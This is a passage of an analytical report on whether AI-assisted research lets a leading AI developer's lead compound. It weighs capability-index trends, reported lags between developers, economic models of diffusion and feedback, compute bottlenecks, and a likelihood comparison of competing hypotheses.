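Epoch AI's scores for released models provide a rough check. The first two rows below use its data to the end of 2025, and the third uses its scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Date | Anthropic's best model (ECI) | Best model from any developer (ECI) |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 126.6 | 126.6 |
| End of September 2025 | 146.4 | 150.0 |
| September 2026 | 164 | 166 |

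Anthropic's pace rose from about 13 points a year in the first period to about 18 in the second, a speed-up of 1.4 times. But the frontier's pace rose only from about 15 points a year to 16. Much of Anthropic's acceleration came from falling behind in the first period and then partly catching up. METR also got a smaller speed-up, 1.4 times, when it included other developers' models. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

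Progress between these three dates was very uneven. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic's index rose by about 8 points between Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April, a gain that had previously taken about six months. Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up at that point ranged from 1.86 to 4.28 times. Five months later, Fable 5.1 was only about 3 points above scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview, so the trend looked much steeper in April than in September. METR also saw data on unreleased models, so it may have detected a speed-up that the public scores did not yet reflect.

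Cunningham and colleagues asked how much each gain in capability adds to research productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 is 16 ECI points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out with Claude Code. Even if research had become four times as productive over those 16 points, each point would have added only about 9%, compounded. In their model, progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips only if each point added at least 15%. They published this in September, before METR's estimate, and expected the 9% to rise.

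### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind looked for a similar speed-up in October 2026 and did not find a significant one. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but the company's internal capability index had kept rising steadily. People still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

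This is good evidence that the coding stage alone need not speed up progress much. AI was writing about the same share of code at Google as it had been at Anthropic in the spring. Google's index could also have stayed steady despite a real benefit from AI, if each improvement was becoming harder to find and AI was making up the difference.

A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, was more enthusiastic. In an interview reported by The News International, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been describing progress since the October analysis, or he may have meant that AI contributed a lot to the work, which could be true even if the rate of progress had not changed. Either way, an executive's general remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, especially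 when it makes the company's product look good.

There are reasons to expect results like Google's more widely. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that AI will help a great deal with research, but that friction will keep overall progress closer to linear than exponential. Agents are good at improving a single score, but the best researchers balance many goals. Extra agents also tend to try similar ideas. A researcher who can make good use of four agents may have no use for 400, because somebody has to think of 400 worthwhile tasks and find the compute for them.

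METR looked for such limits at Anthropic. It observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing return that would stop progress from speeding up further, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). Anthropic and Google may really differ, perhaps because Anthropic moved its researchers to coding agents earlier. But each company's result rests on an index it built for its own models, and nobody has applied one method to both.

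### The acceleration of 2024

An earlier speed-up, around April 2024, can look like a sign of automated research, but its date and size are highly uncertain. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI between December 2021 and December 2025. In the best fit, the pace rises from 8.3 points a year to 15.5 on 8 April 2024. Epoch's 90% intervals run from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up. Only six of the 17 records came before the best-fit date.

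Automation is a poor explanation, because AI was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code at the time and for most of the following year. Reasoning models are a much better explanation. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 without training it to reason at length, scores 137.2, five points below o1, a reasoning model two months older. Epoch AI compared four measures of progress and found that the three that sped up were concentrated in programming and mathematics, which are well suited to the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. The fourth, a version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though there was little early data for it.

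The bend comes five months before o1-preview, probably because of the method used to fit it, so the early date is weaker evidence against this explanation than it seems. The method fits two lines that have to meet. These cannot reproduce a sudden jump, so a jump in late 2024 pulls the bend to an earlier date. On METR's time horizon, the best estimate for the date of a similar acceleration is October 2024, just after o1-preview.

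Epoch AI's test cannot exclude steadily increasing returns, because Epoch did not compare its two lines with the smooth exponential curve that such returns would roughly produce. But an exponential should have kept getting steeper, and the public frontier was still gaining only about 16 points a year in 2026. A new training method that several developers adopted within months explains both the faster pace after 2024 and the lack of a growing lead.

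### What compounding should look like by now

If automated research were making leads compound, followers' lags should lengthen from 2026, but the lag responds slowly. Suppose a follower is 8 ECI points behind and both developers gain 15 points a year, so the lag is 6.4 months. Automated research then makes the leader 1.7 times as fast but doesn't speed up the follower.

| Months after the speed-up | Score gap (ECI points) | Lag (months) |
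|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6.4 |
| 6 | 13.3 | 6.4 |
| 12 | 18.5 | 8.7 |
| 18 | 23.8 | 11.2 |

The score gap grows at once, but the lag does not change for the first six months, because the follower is still passing levels that the leader reached before it sped up. If AI began to have a substantial effect in the spring or summer of 2026, a lag of about six months would have started to lengthen only towards the end of the year. A shorter lag would have started to lengthen sooner.

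The lags already reported have not generally lengthened. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between spring and summer, UK AISI's estimate for hacking also fell, and Raschka's was shorter for Kimi K3.1 Pro than for Kimi K3. Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models was slightly longer in early 2026 than its earlier average, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Most of these measurements came too early to be a fair test. The gap in scores should have reacted faster than the lag in time, but Kimi K3 was only about 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5 in July, by scaling01's provisional estimates. The wider gap on Artificial Analysis's index in December would be expected if leads compound, but November's new American releases could also explain it.

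Comparing Anthropic with Google avoids the long delay, because both were near the frontier. If AI had made Anthropic 1.7 times as fast and Google no faster, Anthropic should have gained about 10 ECI points a year on Google. Instead, Google returned to the frontier during 2026. Any advantage Anthropic had from automated research was evidently too small, or too recent, to outweigh Google's other strengths.

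Followers may also have had the same help, as Alibaba did when it used Claude in its own research. The gap would be steady if AI were speeding up everyone's research by a similar amount or not speeding it up at all, so the direct measurements inside companies are still needed to tell which is happening.

Raschka measured general lags for only two models released by followers after the summer, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. The difference between those lags is larger than any change automated research could plausibly have caused in so short a time.

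Compute spending makes even a longer series hard to interpret. In spring 2026, Todd estimated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. A company whose income grows that fast can buy more chips than its rivals and pull ahead without automated research. It can also run more automated researchers on those chips, which would make the two causes almost impossible to separate from outside. If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, the new American limits on their use of chips abroad could explain it just as well as automated research.

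## What models predict for a gap once AI does the research

The gap equation, d*g*/d*t* = λ*g*, combines everything that helps or hurts a leader into one number, λ. Sytsma's RAND model splits λ into parts, which shows more clearly which kind of feedback would have to be strong for a lead to compound. Sytsma mainly studies the income gap between two economies, but the equations also describe the gap in AI.

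### The RAND model

The model has a leader and a follower, each a country or a bloc of countries. Four gaps separate them: *x* in the quality of their AI, *z* in how widely their economies use it, *h* in the hardware available to run it, and *y* in income. Each gap is a natural logarithm, so *x* = 0 means parity, and *x* = 0.5 means that the leader's AI is about 1.65 times as good. Three equations give the change in the gaps per year:

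d*x*/d*t* = *φ* + *λ*₁*x* + *βz*

d*z*/d*t* = *ξ* + *ρx* + *λ*₂*z* − *τ* × max(*z* − *h*, 0)

d*h*/d*t* = *ψ* + *μy* + *λ*₃*h*

The terms *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ* represent head starts, which last between three months and two years and then fade. The other coefficients determine what happens afterwards.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *λ*₁ | Effect of the quality gap on its own growth: negative if knowledge spreads, positive if better AI helps to build better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
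| *λ*₂ | Speed at which the follower catches up in using AI | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| *λ*₃ | Speed at which the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| *β* | How much wider use improves the AI | 0 to 1 |
| *ρ* | How much better AI widens its use | 0 to 1 |
| *μ* | How much extra income goes into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

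If hardware is plentiful, the gaps in quality and use both shrink to nothing only when

*λ*₁ + *λ*₂ < 0 and *λ*₁*λ*₂ > *βρ*

If *λ*₁ = −0.14, which on its own would halve a quality gap in about five years, and *λ*₂ = −0.2, a quality gap of *x* sustains a gap in use of *ρx*/0.2. That gap in use adds *βρx*/0.2 a year to the quality gap, while the spread of knowledge removes 0.14*x*. The quality gap therefore grows once *βρ* exceeds 0.14 × 0.2, or 0.028, even though knowledge is spreading as fast as before.

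Values of 0.17 for both *β* and *ρ* are enough to cross this threshold, which is low compared with the range Sytsma considers. If both are 0.1, the gap still closes, but it eventually takes more than ten years to halve instead of five. If both are 0.3, the gap eventually doubles about every five years.

When hardware is scarce, a slower loop takes over, in which better AI raises income, income buys hardware, hardware allows wider use, and wider use improves the AI. If capital moves quickly to wherever it earns most, this loop widens the gap when *βμ* > *λ*₁(*λ*₃ + *μ*). With *λ*₁ = −0.14, *λ*₃ = −0.2 and *μ* = 0.05, *β* would have to exceed 0.42. With *μ* = 0.01, it would have to exceed 2.66, which is far outside the range in the table, so a hardware shortage usually restrains a leader that reinvests little of its income.

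If *λ*₁ is positive, however, no other coefficient can stabilise the gap while hardware is plentiful. *λ*₂ is always negative, so *λ*₁*λ*₂ is also negative and cannot exceed *βρ*. Even *λ*₁ = 0.01 makes the gap grow, though perhaps very slowly. Sytsma calls this case an intelligence explosion, a term that suggests faster growth than the condition guarantees.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random coefficients from these ranges. Between 76% and 80% of runs diverged, depending on the head start and how quickly capital moved. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. The head start had little effect on whether a run diverged, but it affected how far. When capital moved quickly, 46% of runs with a three-month head start reached the 100-fold gap, compared with 62% of those with a two-year head start.

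Sytsma then tested two policies that a follower might adopt once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and its hardware investment. "Ecosystem containment" tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. The percentages below are for the strongest version of each policy.

| Main cause of the divergence | Runs reaching a 100-fold income gap | Prevented by denial | Prevented by containment |
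|---|---|---|---|
| Better AI helping to build better AI (*λ*₁ > 0) | 1,942 | 11.5% | 0.8% |
| Income buying hardware (80 runs) or wider use improving the AI (2 runs) | 82 | 92.8% | 19.3% |

Runs with a positive *λ*₁ took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and the others took longer. Early action, before the gap reached fivefold, helped most in the runs with a positive *λ*₁, where strong denial then prevented about 25% of the extreme outcomes. In the other runs, strong denial worked about as well when it began somewhat later, but weaker denial worked less well the later it began. Only two extreme runs depended mainly on wider use improving the AI, because the growing use soon ran into a hardware shortage, and the leader then needed income to buy more hardware.

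*λ*₁ is positive in 96% of extreme outcomes partly because of the ranges Sytsma chose. If *λ*₁ is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.30 and 0.50, it is positive in five out of eight runs, whatever their outcome. The policies' weak effect also depends on their size. Strong denial lowers *λ*₁ by only 0.06, so a gap that was reinforcing itself at a rate of 0.3 continues to do so at 0.24.

The upper limit of 0.5 comes from a chain of rough assumptions. Sytsma starts from software progress of about 1.4 log units a year, equivalent to doubling every six months, and supposes that automated research makes the leader four times as fast. Half of the extra progress affects the general quality of the AI, and a quarter of that stays with the leader after diffusion:

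0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

With the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues estimated for Anthropic, the same formula gives 0.12. Sytsma treats this result as *λ*₁, but it is the number of log units a year by which the leader pulls further ahead, whereas *λ*₁ multiplies the existing gap. The two amounts are equal only when the gap is one log unit, which means the leader's AI is about 2.7 times as good. The formula understates how fast the leader would initially pull away if the gap is smaller than that, and overstates it if the gap is larger.

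Sytsma notes in a footnote that runaway divergence also depends on the equations being linear. If followers catch up faster when they are further behind, perhaps because there is more to copy, a gap that would have grown without limit settles at a very large but finite size. For example, suppose a gap of 8 points grows at 50% a year, minus 2 percentage points for every point of the gap. It would stop growing at 25 points. But it would reach about 11 points after one year and 14 after two, which is fast enough to look like a compounding lead.

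### Why a steady lag can hide an accelerating leader

Stronger catch-up at larger gaps also affects the calendar lag. The following is an illustration, not an estimate from the record. Suppose a follower does no research of its own and closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month by learning from the leader:

follower's speed = *δ* × gap

If the leader moves at a constant speed *v*, the gap settles where both move equally fast, at *v*/*δ*. The lag is the time the leader needs to cover that distance, so

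lag = (*v*/*δ*) / *v* = 1/*δ*

The leader's speed cancels out. With *δ* = 0.125 the lag is eight months, whether the leader gains one point a month or ten.

If the leader doubles its speed from one point a month to two and keeps it there, the gap grows from 8 points to 12.2 after six months, but the lag falls to 6.2 months. The lag falls because the follower is speeding up while still passing levels that the leader reached slowly. After two years the gap is 15.6 points and the lag is 7.8 months, almost where it started. In the earlier example, where automated research made the leader 1.7 times as fast, the lag grew from 6.4 months to 11.2 because the follower did not speed up at all.

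An exponentially growing leader leads to the same problem. If the leader's level is e^(*rt*), the follower settles at a constant fraction *k* of it. The follower's speed is then *rk* times the leader's level, and the gap is (1 − *k*) times that level. Diffusion requires *rk* = *δ*(1 − *k*), which gives *k* = *δ*/(*r* + *δ*). The lag is the time in which the leader grew from that fraction to its present level:

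lag = ln(1 + *r*/*δ*) / *r*

With *δ* = 0.125 and *r* = 0.1, the leader's level doubles about every seven months and the lag is ln(1.8)/0.1, or 5.9 months. The lag stays constant while the score gap more than triples every year. The lag behind a leader with constant speed is eight months, so an accelerating leader would appear to have a smaller lead when the lead is measured in months.

How well this describes real developers depends on whether diffusion keeps up with a growing gap. A follower with limited chips may be unable to use everything it learns, and its lag would then lengthen after all.

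### A follower with its own research

The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes a follower that does some research of its own. The economist Li Gan built it to work out how long the United States and China could keep to an agreed pause in AI development, but part of it covers an ordinary race. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates the work of machine-learning engineers, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and research is ten times as productive with AI at level 1 as at level 0. At full speed, the leader gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months and covers the second half of the scale in the last three months.

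The follower's speed has two parts:

follower's speed = own research + *δ* × gap

Gan sets *δ* at 0.106 a month. The follower starts six months behind, and diffusion supplies 81% of its initial progress. At the same capability and date, the follower's own research would be 13% as fast as the leader's. With these values, Gan's equations imply roughly the following race if neither side slows down.

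| Months | Leader | Follower | Gap | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.06 | 0.06 | 6.0 |
| 9 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 5.8 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 4.9 |

The capability gap grows elevenfold, even though the follower's lag in time shrinks by a month. When the leader reaches the top of the scale, the follower is only about a third of the way up, but someone who tracked only the lag would report that the follower was catching up.

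Gan also asks how slowly a leader can go without losing its lead. Let the leader's speed be *v* and the follower's own research speed be *s*, both constant. The gap then moves towards

(*v* − *s*)/*δ*

Diffusion shrinks as the gap closes and disappears when the two are level, so a leader whose research is at least as fast as the follower's *own* never falls behind. A slower leader falls behind unless it reaches the end of the scale first. In Gan's full model, a leader that normally spends 50% of its compute on capability research could cut this to 0.86% and stay just ahead. If it spent 0.5% on capability research and 25% on safety, the follower would overtake it after about 20 months.

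If a leader with a six-month lead stops altogether, the follower needs 12 months to draw level, because most of the follower's speed came from the gap, which is now closing. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much compute as the leader and relied entirely on its own research would need only 4.4 months. The same lag can therefore pose very different threats to a leader, depending on how much of the follower's progress is borrowed.

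In the model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it to 13.3. But the size of these effects depends on the high share of progress that Gan attributes to diffusion, which nobody has measured. Gan calculated that share from the lag and the 12-month catch-up time, both judgements from an AI Futures Project scenario. In a simpler version with constant speeds and the same catch-up time, a four-month lag would put the share at 94% and an eight-month lag would put it at 58%.

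### Building on the leader's model

Gan assumes that borrowing stops helping a follower once it is level with the leader, so in Gan's model diffusion alone can never put the follower ahead. Whitfill's fast-follower argument challenges this assumption, because a follower that builds its next model with the leader's latest one could overtake the leader.

In Gan's equations, the follower learns the leader's methods but does its research with its own weaker AI. If it could rent the leader's AI instead, its research would become more productive as soon as the leader's did. By Gan's formula, a gap of 0.3 makes the leader's research twice as productive as the follower's for the same compute, and renting would remove that advantage. The follower would still need chips for training and experiments, so this argument is strongest when the two developers have similar amounts of compute.

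*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models how such exchanges affect a group of developers, using the idea of a reproduction number from epidemiology. A developer's number is the strength of the feedback from better AI to its research, divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Each improvement leads to larger ones later if the number is above 1, but its effects die away if the number is below 1.

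Improvements can also pass between developers, in which case the group's combined feedback can exceed 1 even if no single developer's does. Suppose two identical developers each get 0.7 from their own feedback and 0.4 from the other's improvements. An improvement they share is multiplied by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1, so their progress speeds up, while an advantage only one has is multiplied by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, so it fades. AI development would have increasing returns, yet the two developers would still converge. If each instead got 1.2 from its own feedback and only 0.1 from the other's improvements, an advantage would be multiplied by 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1, and any gap between them would grow.

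Burtsev compares scenarios using made-up numbers. When developers share little, their capabilities gradually diverge. When they share a lot, the first developer gets from human-level AI to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years instead of 6.1, even though each developer's feedback is weaker and total research effort is 20% lower.

Leaders could respond by keeping their best models for their own research and selling weaker or more specialised versions, or products made with the strongest AI. They could also limit how much each customer can use, since running thousands of automated researchers takes a lot of compute. None of these measures would help much if someone stole the model's parameters.

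If the leader delayed every release by the same amount of time, its lead would grow once and then stay constant. In the illustration with *δ* = 0.125, a follower that can learn only from models the leader finished at least three months ago trails by 11 months instead of eight. To extend the lead further, the leader would have to keep lengthening the delay or stop releasing models from which followers can learn. Either would reduce the revenue it needs to buy chips.

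### When feedback is strong enough

All these results depend on how much improvements in AI speed up research. Suppose two developers have the same fixed numbers of researchers and chips and learn nothing from each other. Both follow the same path, one some months behind the other, so the lag never changes. Their algorithmic efficiency is higher when they need less compute to reach a given capability. The ratio between their efficiencies can still grow or shrink. It grows only if efficiency's percentage growth rate rises as efficiency rises.

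In what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, a 1% improvement in efficiency raises the amount of new improvement per month by more than 1%. Part of this effect comes directly from existing ideas, which may make the next ones easier or harder to find, and part comes from better AI doing more of the research. If the total increase is 0.8%, progress slows in percentage terms and a leader's advantage shrinks even without diffusion. If it is 1.2%, the advantage grows until diffusion or some bottleneck stops it.

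In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026), of the research organisation GovAI, estimates about an even chance of meeting a similar condition. Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. AI has to do a larger share of research tasks, or the tasks left to people will slow research down. It also has to do more work with each chip, or a fixed number of chips will be spread too thinly over the newly automated tasks. For each kind, Tadepalli estimates how many times progress doubles when total research effort doubles. The condition is met only if both figures are above 1.

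The estimate for the range of tasks is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the estimate for the work per chip is 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of simulations, and in 80% of them the work per chip is the weaker side. The share with self-sustaining acceleration rises from 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% figure mostly reflects uncertainty about that rate.

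Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs the automated researchers. It leaves out the compute needed to test their ideas and train the next AI model, which many people expect to be the bottleneck.

### The compute bottleneck

Economists describe this kind of bottleneck with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Here the inputs are research labour, human or automated, and compute for experiments. Suppose both matter equally at the start, and automation then multiplies labour by 100 without adding compute. If the elasticity is 2, research output rises 30-fold, because careful thought can replace many experiments. If it is 1, output rises tenfold. If it is 0.5, output nearly doubles, and even unlimited labour could not more than double it.

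Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from spending at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek up to 2024. When they counted compute in the ordinary way, they got 2.58, which would mean that labour easily replaces compute. When they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is within the margin of error of zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. They preferred the second version, although much of their data was guesswork. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

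Training compute could also be a bottleneck. Most algorithmic improvements have helped large models more than small ones, possibly because developers sought methods that worked at growing scale. If this is instead a lasting feature of the algorithms, automated researchers might discover methods that bring little benefit until someone has the chips to train a much larger model.

A shortage of compute would make a lead depend more on how many chips a developer has. Automated researchers can copy themselves, but chips take years to add in large numbers, and a follower cannot copy them from the leader. A developer with ten times as many chips might therefore stay ahead for a long time without its lead compounding. The lead could still compound through the revenue loop, which Cunningham and colleagues include in their model but expect to be slower than the research loop.

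In these models, an acceleration could also start and then stall. If training a model takes two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by no more than half. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. The leader would pull ahead during the acceleration, and followers could close much of the gap after it ended.

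### Lambert's argument from friction

Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects, expects losses of this kind at every stage and calls the result "lossy self-improvement". Lambert says a runaway loop is possible only if models can keep improving their successors, each generation brings bigger gains than the last, and no friction builds up.

One reason to doubt that these conditions will hold is that users often don't notice an improvement in a measured score. Lambert, who trains models, says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without making the model worse at something else. Lambert also recalls the excitement around AutoML, a field that tried to automate the design of machine-learning models but never changed Lambert's job as a researcher.

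Another reason is Amdahl's law in computing. If a tenth of a job cannot be divided among workers, adding workers can never make the whole job more than ten times as fast. Lambert expects the judgement of a few top researchers and the time needed to run experiments to be the part that cannot be divided. A company's leaders will also have to allocate scarce compute, and Lambert doubts they will give billions of dollars' worth to AI systems working alone.

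Part of Lambert's argument already looks weaker. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than the best human experts, and Lambert had expected a similar kind of judgement to remain scarce. But the tasks were much smaller than building a frontier model, so the result does not test Lambert's point about balancing many goals at once.

Even with friction, followers might not catch up. Lambert thinks two or perhaps three companies are consolidating their hold on the best models and the resources to build the next ones. If progress stays roughly linear and those companies keep their advantage in compute, their lead could last for years without compounding.

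Whitfill and Tom Cunningham considered most of these bottlenecks in a July note for METR (2026). They found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They were most uncertain about how much an increase in a model's capabilities speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. AI companies could measure this more directly than anyone else. For instance, nobody outside them has data on how much they spend on running AI for their own research.

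## Whether the record refutes increasing returns

On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported. In those narratives, one company's model would improve itself and leave all the others behind. Sacks wrote that instead the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and each model was developing its own specialities. The economist Tyler Cowen agreed and reprinted the whole post in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

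People who think leads in AI erode usually point to how easily knowledge spreads. Legal scholars writing for Lawfare call AI knowledge "leaky". The Modern War Institute at West Point calls this "idea fluidity" and argues that rivals now need months or even weeks to replicate a breakthrough that would once have taken them years or decades. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that extra data and compute bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to advance the frontier than to catch up with it. But the paper treats the question as open, because AI might find more efficient ways to train its successors, and those successors might find even better ones.

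Sacks was right that companies could not keep overtaking one another if one of them had achieved a rapid take-off. Their doing so shows that none had achieved one by August 2025, but not that none will. Sacks conceded that the situation "could change". Other officials went further, and one said that the early arrival of human-level AI had been "disproven". The blog post *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* compares such claims to deciding in February 2020 that a Covid warning from November 2019 was a false alarm because nobody you know has caught it yet.

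Not everyone who feared AI expected a single leader. Four months before Sacks's post, a writer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, published *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a critique of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one fictional company stays ahead. The critique calls it "very wrong" to treat one developer as three or more months ahead of its competitors, and predicts fiercer competition than the scenario does.

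### Too early, offset or badly measured

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told Dario Amodei that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were "just shifting around the podium every few months", and asked why the company with the best coding model did not gain a lasting advantage. Amodei answered that AI was speeding up progress by 15–20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier (about when Sacks was writing), and that the effect had only just become large enough to matter.

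Amodei's figures are a guess about his own company's product, but speedups of that size would have been hard to detect in the gaps between developers. If the frontier gains 15 points a year on the ECI, a developer that is 5% faster gains an extra 0.75 points a year, and one that is 20% faster gains an extra 3. The margin of error on a single model's score is usually larger than either gain.

Others think the record comes from a period before the important feedback began. Second Thoughts attributes the strength of OpenAI and Anthropic to early success that attracted money, customers and talent, and says AI began to accelerate its own development only in 2026. Amadori and colleagues quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who criticizes talk of an AI race but finds it plausible that a "phase change" will eventually let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies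 Aren't Races* accepts that a six-month lead could be decisive if AI improved itself in a critical feedback loop, but doubts that this will happen while compute is so often the limit.

A different explanation is that the feedback was already working but diffusion cancelled it out. Amodei also gave this explanation, telling Patel that Anthropic was "not perfectly good" at preventing other companies from using its models internally. In April 2026 Epoch AI described the help leaders got from their own AI as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and thought followers could offset part of their compute disadvantage through distillation. Sytsma writes that DeepSeek's success with R1 may mean that the race evens out, or only that one route to dominance was temporarily blocked. *The Great AI Game*, a report from the Austrian institute oiip, calls the repeated catch-up of open models a "rubber-band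 dynamic" and an equaliser "for now".

Finally, some of the convergence may come from how people measure it. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* warns against judging all past models by one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits the models of a particular era. Interconnects thinks single scores capture the frontier poorly, and Second Thoughts says Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use. The size of the gap also depends on whether one counts back or forward. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on the ECI when counting back, but, counting forward, expected Moonshot to need 8.6 months from the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview to match it.

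Poor measurement explains a small gap better than it explains a steady one. A test that always showed half of the true gap would still show growth if the true gap were growing. Measurement error can hide a compounding lead only if the error grows too, as it does when a benchmark saturates or when leaders hold their models back for longer. Such errors matter less in comparisons between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which have similar resources and have all held first place on major leaderboards.

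### A likelihood comparison

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more likely under that hypothesis. In symbols,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence under one hypothesis / its probability under the other)

Three hypotheses are worth comparing.

- **No returns:** better AI does not make the next gain noticeably easier for the developer that owns it.
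- **Late returns:** it does, but only once AI does a large share of the research, which was not yet the case before 2026.
- **Early returns:** user data and revenue have been widening leads since 2023, faster than diffusion has been narrowing them.

The probabilities in the table are illustrative judgements. Someone else would choose different ones, but the arithmetic shows which choices matter.

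| What happened | No returns | Late returns | Early returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five rivals matched GPT-4 within 16 months | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Six rivals released reasoning models within nine months of o1-preview | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Google fell behind and returned to the frontier in 2026 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Lags reported up to December 2026 did not generally lengthen | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| All four (product) | 0.147 | 0.101 | 0.0054 |

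Early returns get 0.3 in the first row, rather than a value near zero, because OpenAI may have chosen to pause after GPT-4. They get only 0.15 for Google's comeback because, if returns had increased early, a company that had lost customers and prestige to its rivals would have struggled to recover. The values for late returns differ from those for no returns only in the last two rows, and only slightly, because automated research had at most a few months to affect the gaps.

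On these numbers, the record is 27 times as likely with no returns as with early returns, but only 1.5 times as likely with no returns as with late returns. Someone who first gave the three hypotheses equal probability would end with 58% on no returns, 40% on late returns and 2% on early returns. Someone who first gave early returns 90%, and split the rest equally between the other two, would end with 28% on early returns.

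The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | No returns against early returns | No returns against late returns |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 27 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| The four rows overlap, and carry only as much information as two | 5 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| The lags are too badly measured to count | 12 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Early returns make each row three-quarters as likely as no returns do | 3 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
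| Data and revenue feedback had a 50% chance of being cancelled by diffusion | 1.9 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| Automated research should already have widened the gaps (0.2 and 0.3 in the last two rows) | 27 to 1 | 6 to 1 |

The fifth row matters most. The record is strong evidence that feedback from data and revenue did not outweigh diffusion. It provides very little evidence about whether weaker feedback existed, because the gaps between developers show only the net effect of the two.

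Other evidence does suggest that the data and revenue loops were weak. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, ranked five American developers in several areas when it predicted who would lead at the end of 2026. It ranked Anthropic last in data and compute but first in model quality. Google was first in data and compute and second in model quality. According to Interconnects, research compute, purchased data and user data each give a developer only a small advantage.

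Second Thoughts had expected the loop of money, customers and talent to have a stronger effect than it did. In spring 2026 it wrote that Google did not seem able to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic, that there was no obvious reason to think Meta would ever produce a cutting-edge general model, and that competitors would find it very hard to catch up. It also cautioned against counting Google out. By November Google and Meta were both back near the top of Arena, and Google had also caught up with OpenAI on Artificial Analysis's index.

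Measurements made inside companies can distinguish no returns from late returns better than the gaps can. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast (1.7 times from AI alone, by Lifland and colleagues' calculation), while Google DeepMind found no significant acceleration in its own. If this pair of results had a 10% chance with no returns and a 25% chance with late returns, late returns would become the likelier of the two, at odds of 1.7 to 1. One heavily redacted investigation would then have outweighed nearly four years of leaderboards, more because the leaderboards are uninformative on this point than because the investigation is good.

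### The 2023 forecast

In its 2023 pitch, Anthropic forecast that nobody would catch up in "subsequent cycles" with the companies that made the best 2025 and 2026 models. It described its planned model as a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", according to the TechCrunch report that Amadori and colleagues quote. The forecast therefore seems to have relied at least partly on AI helping to train AI. It has barely been tested, because the cycles after the 2026 models have yet to come.

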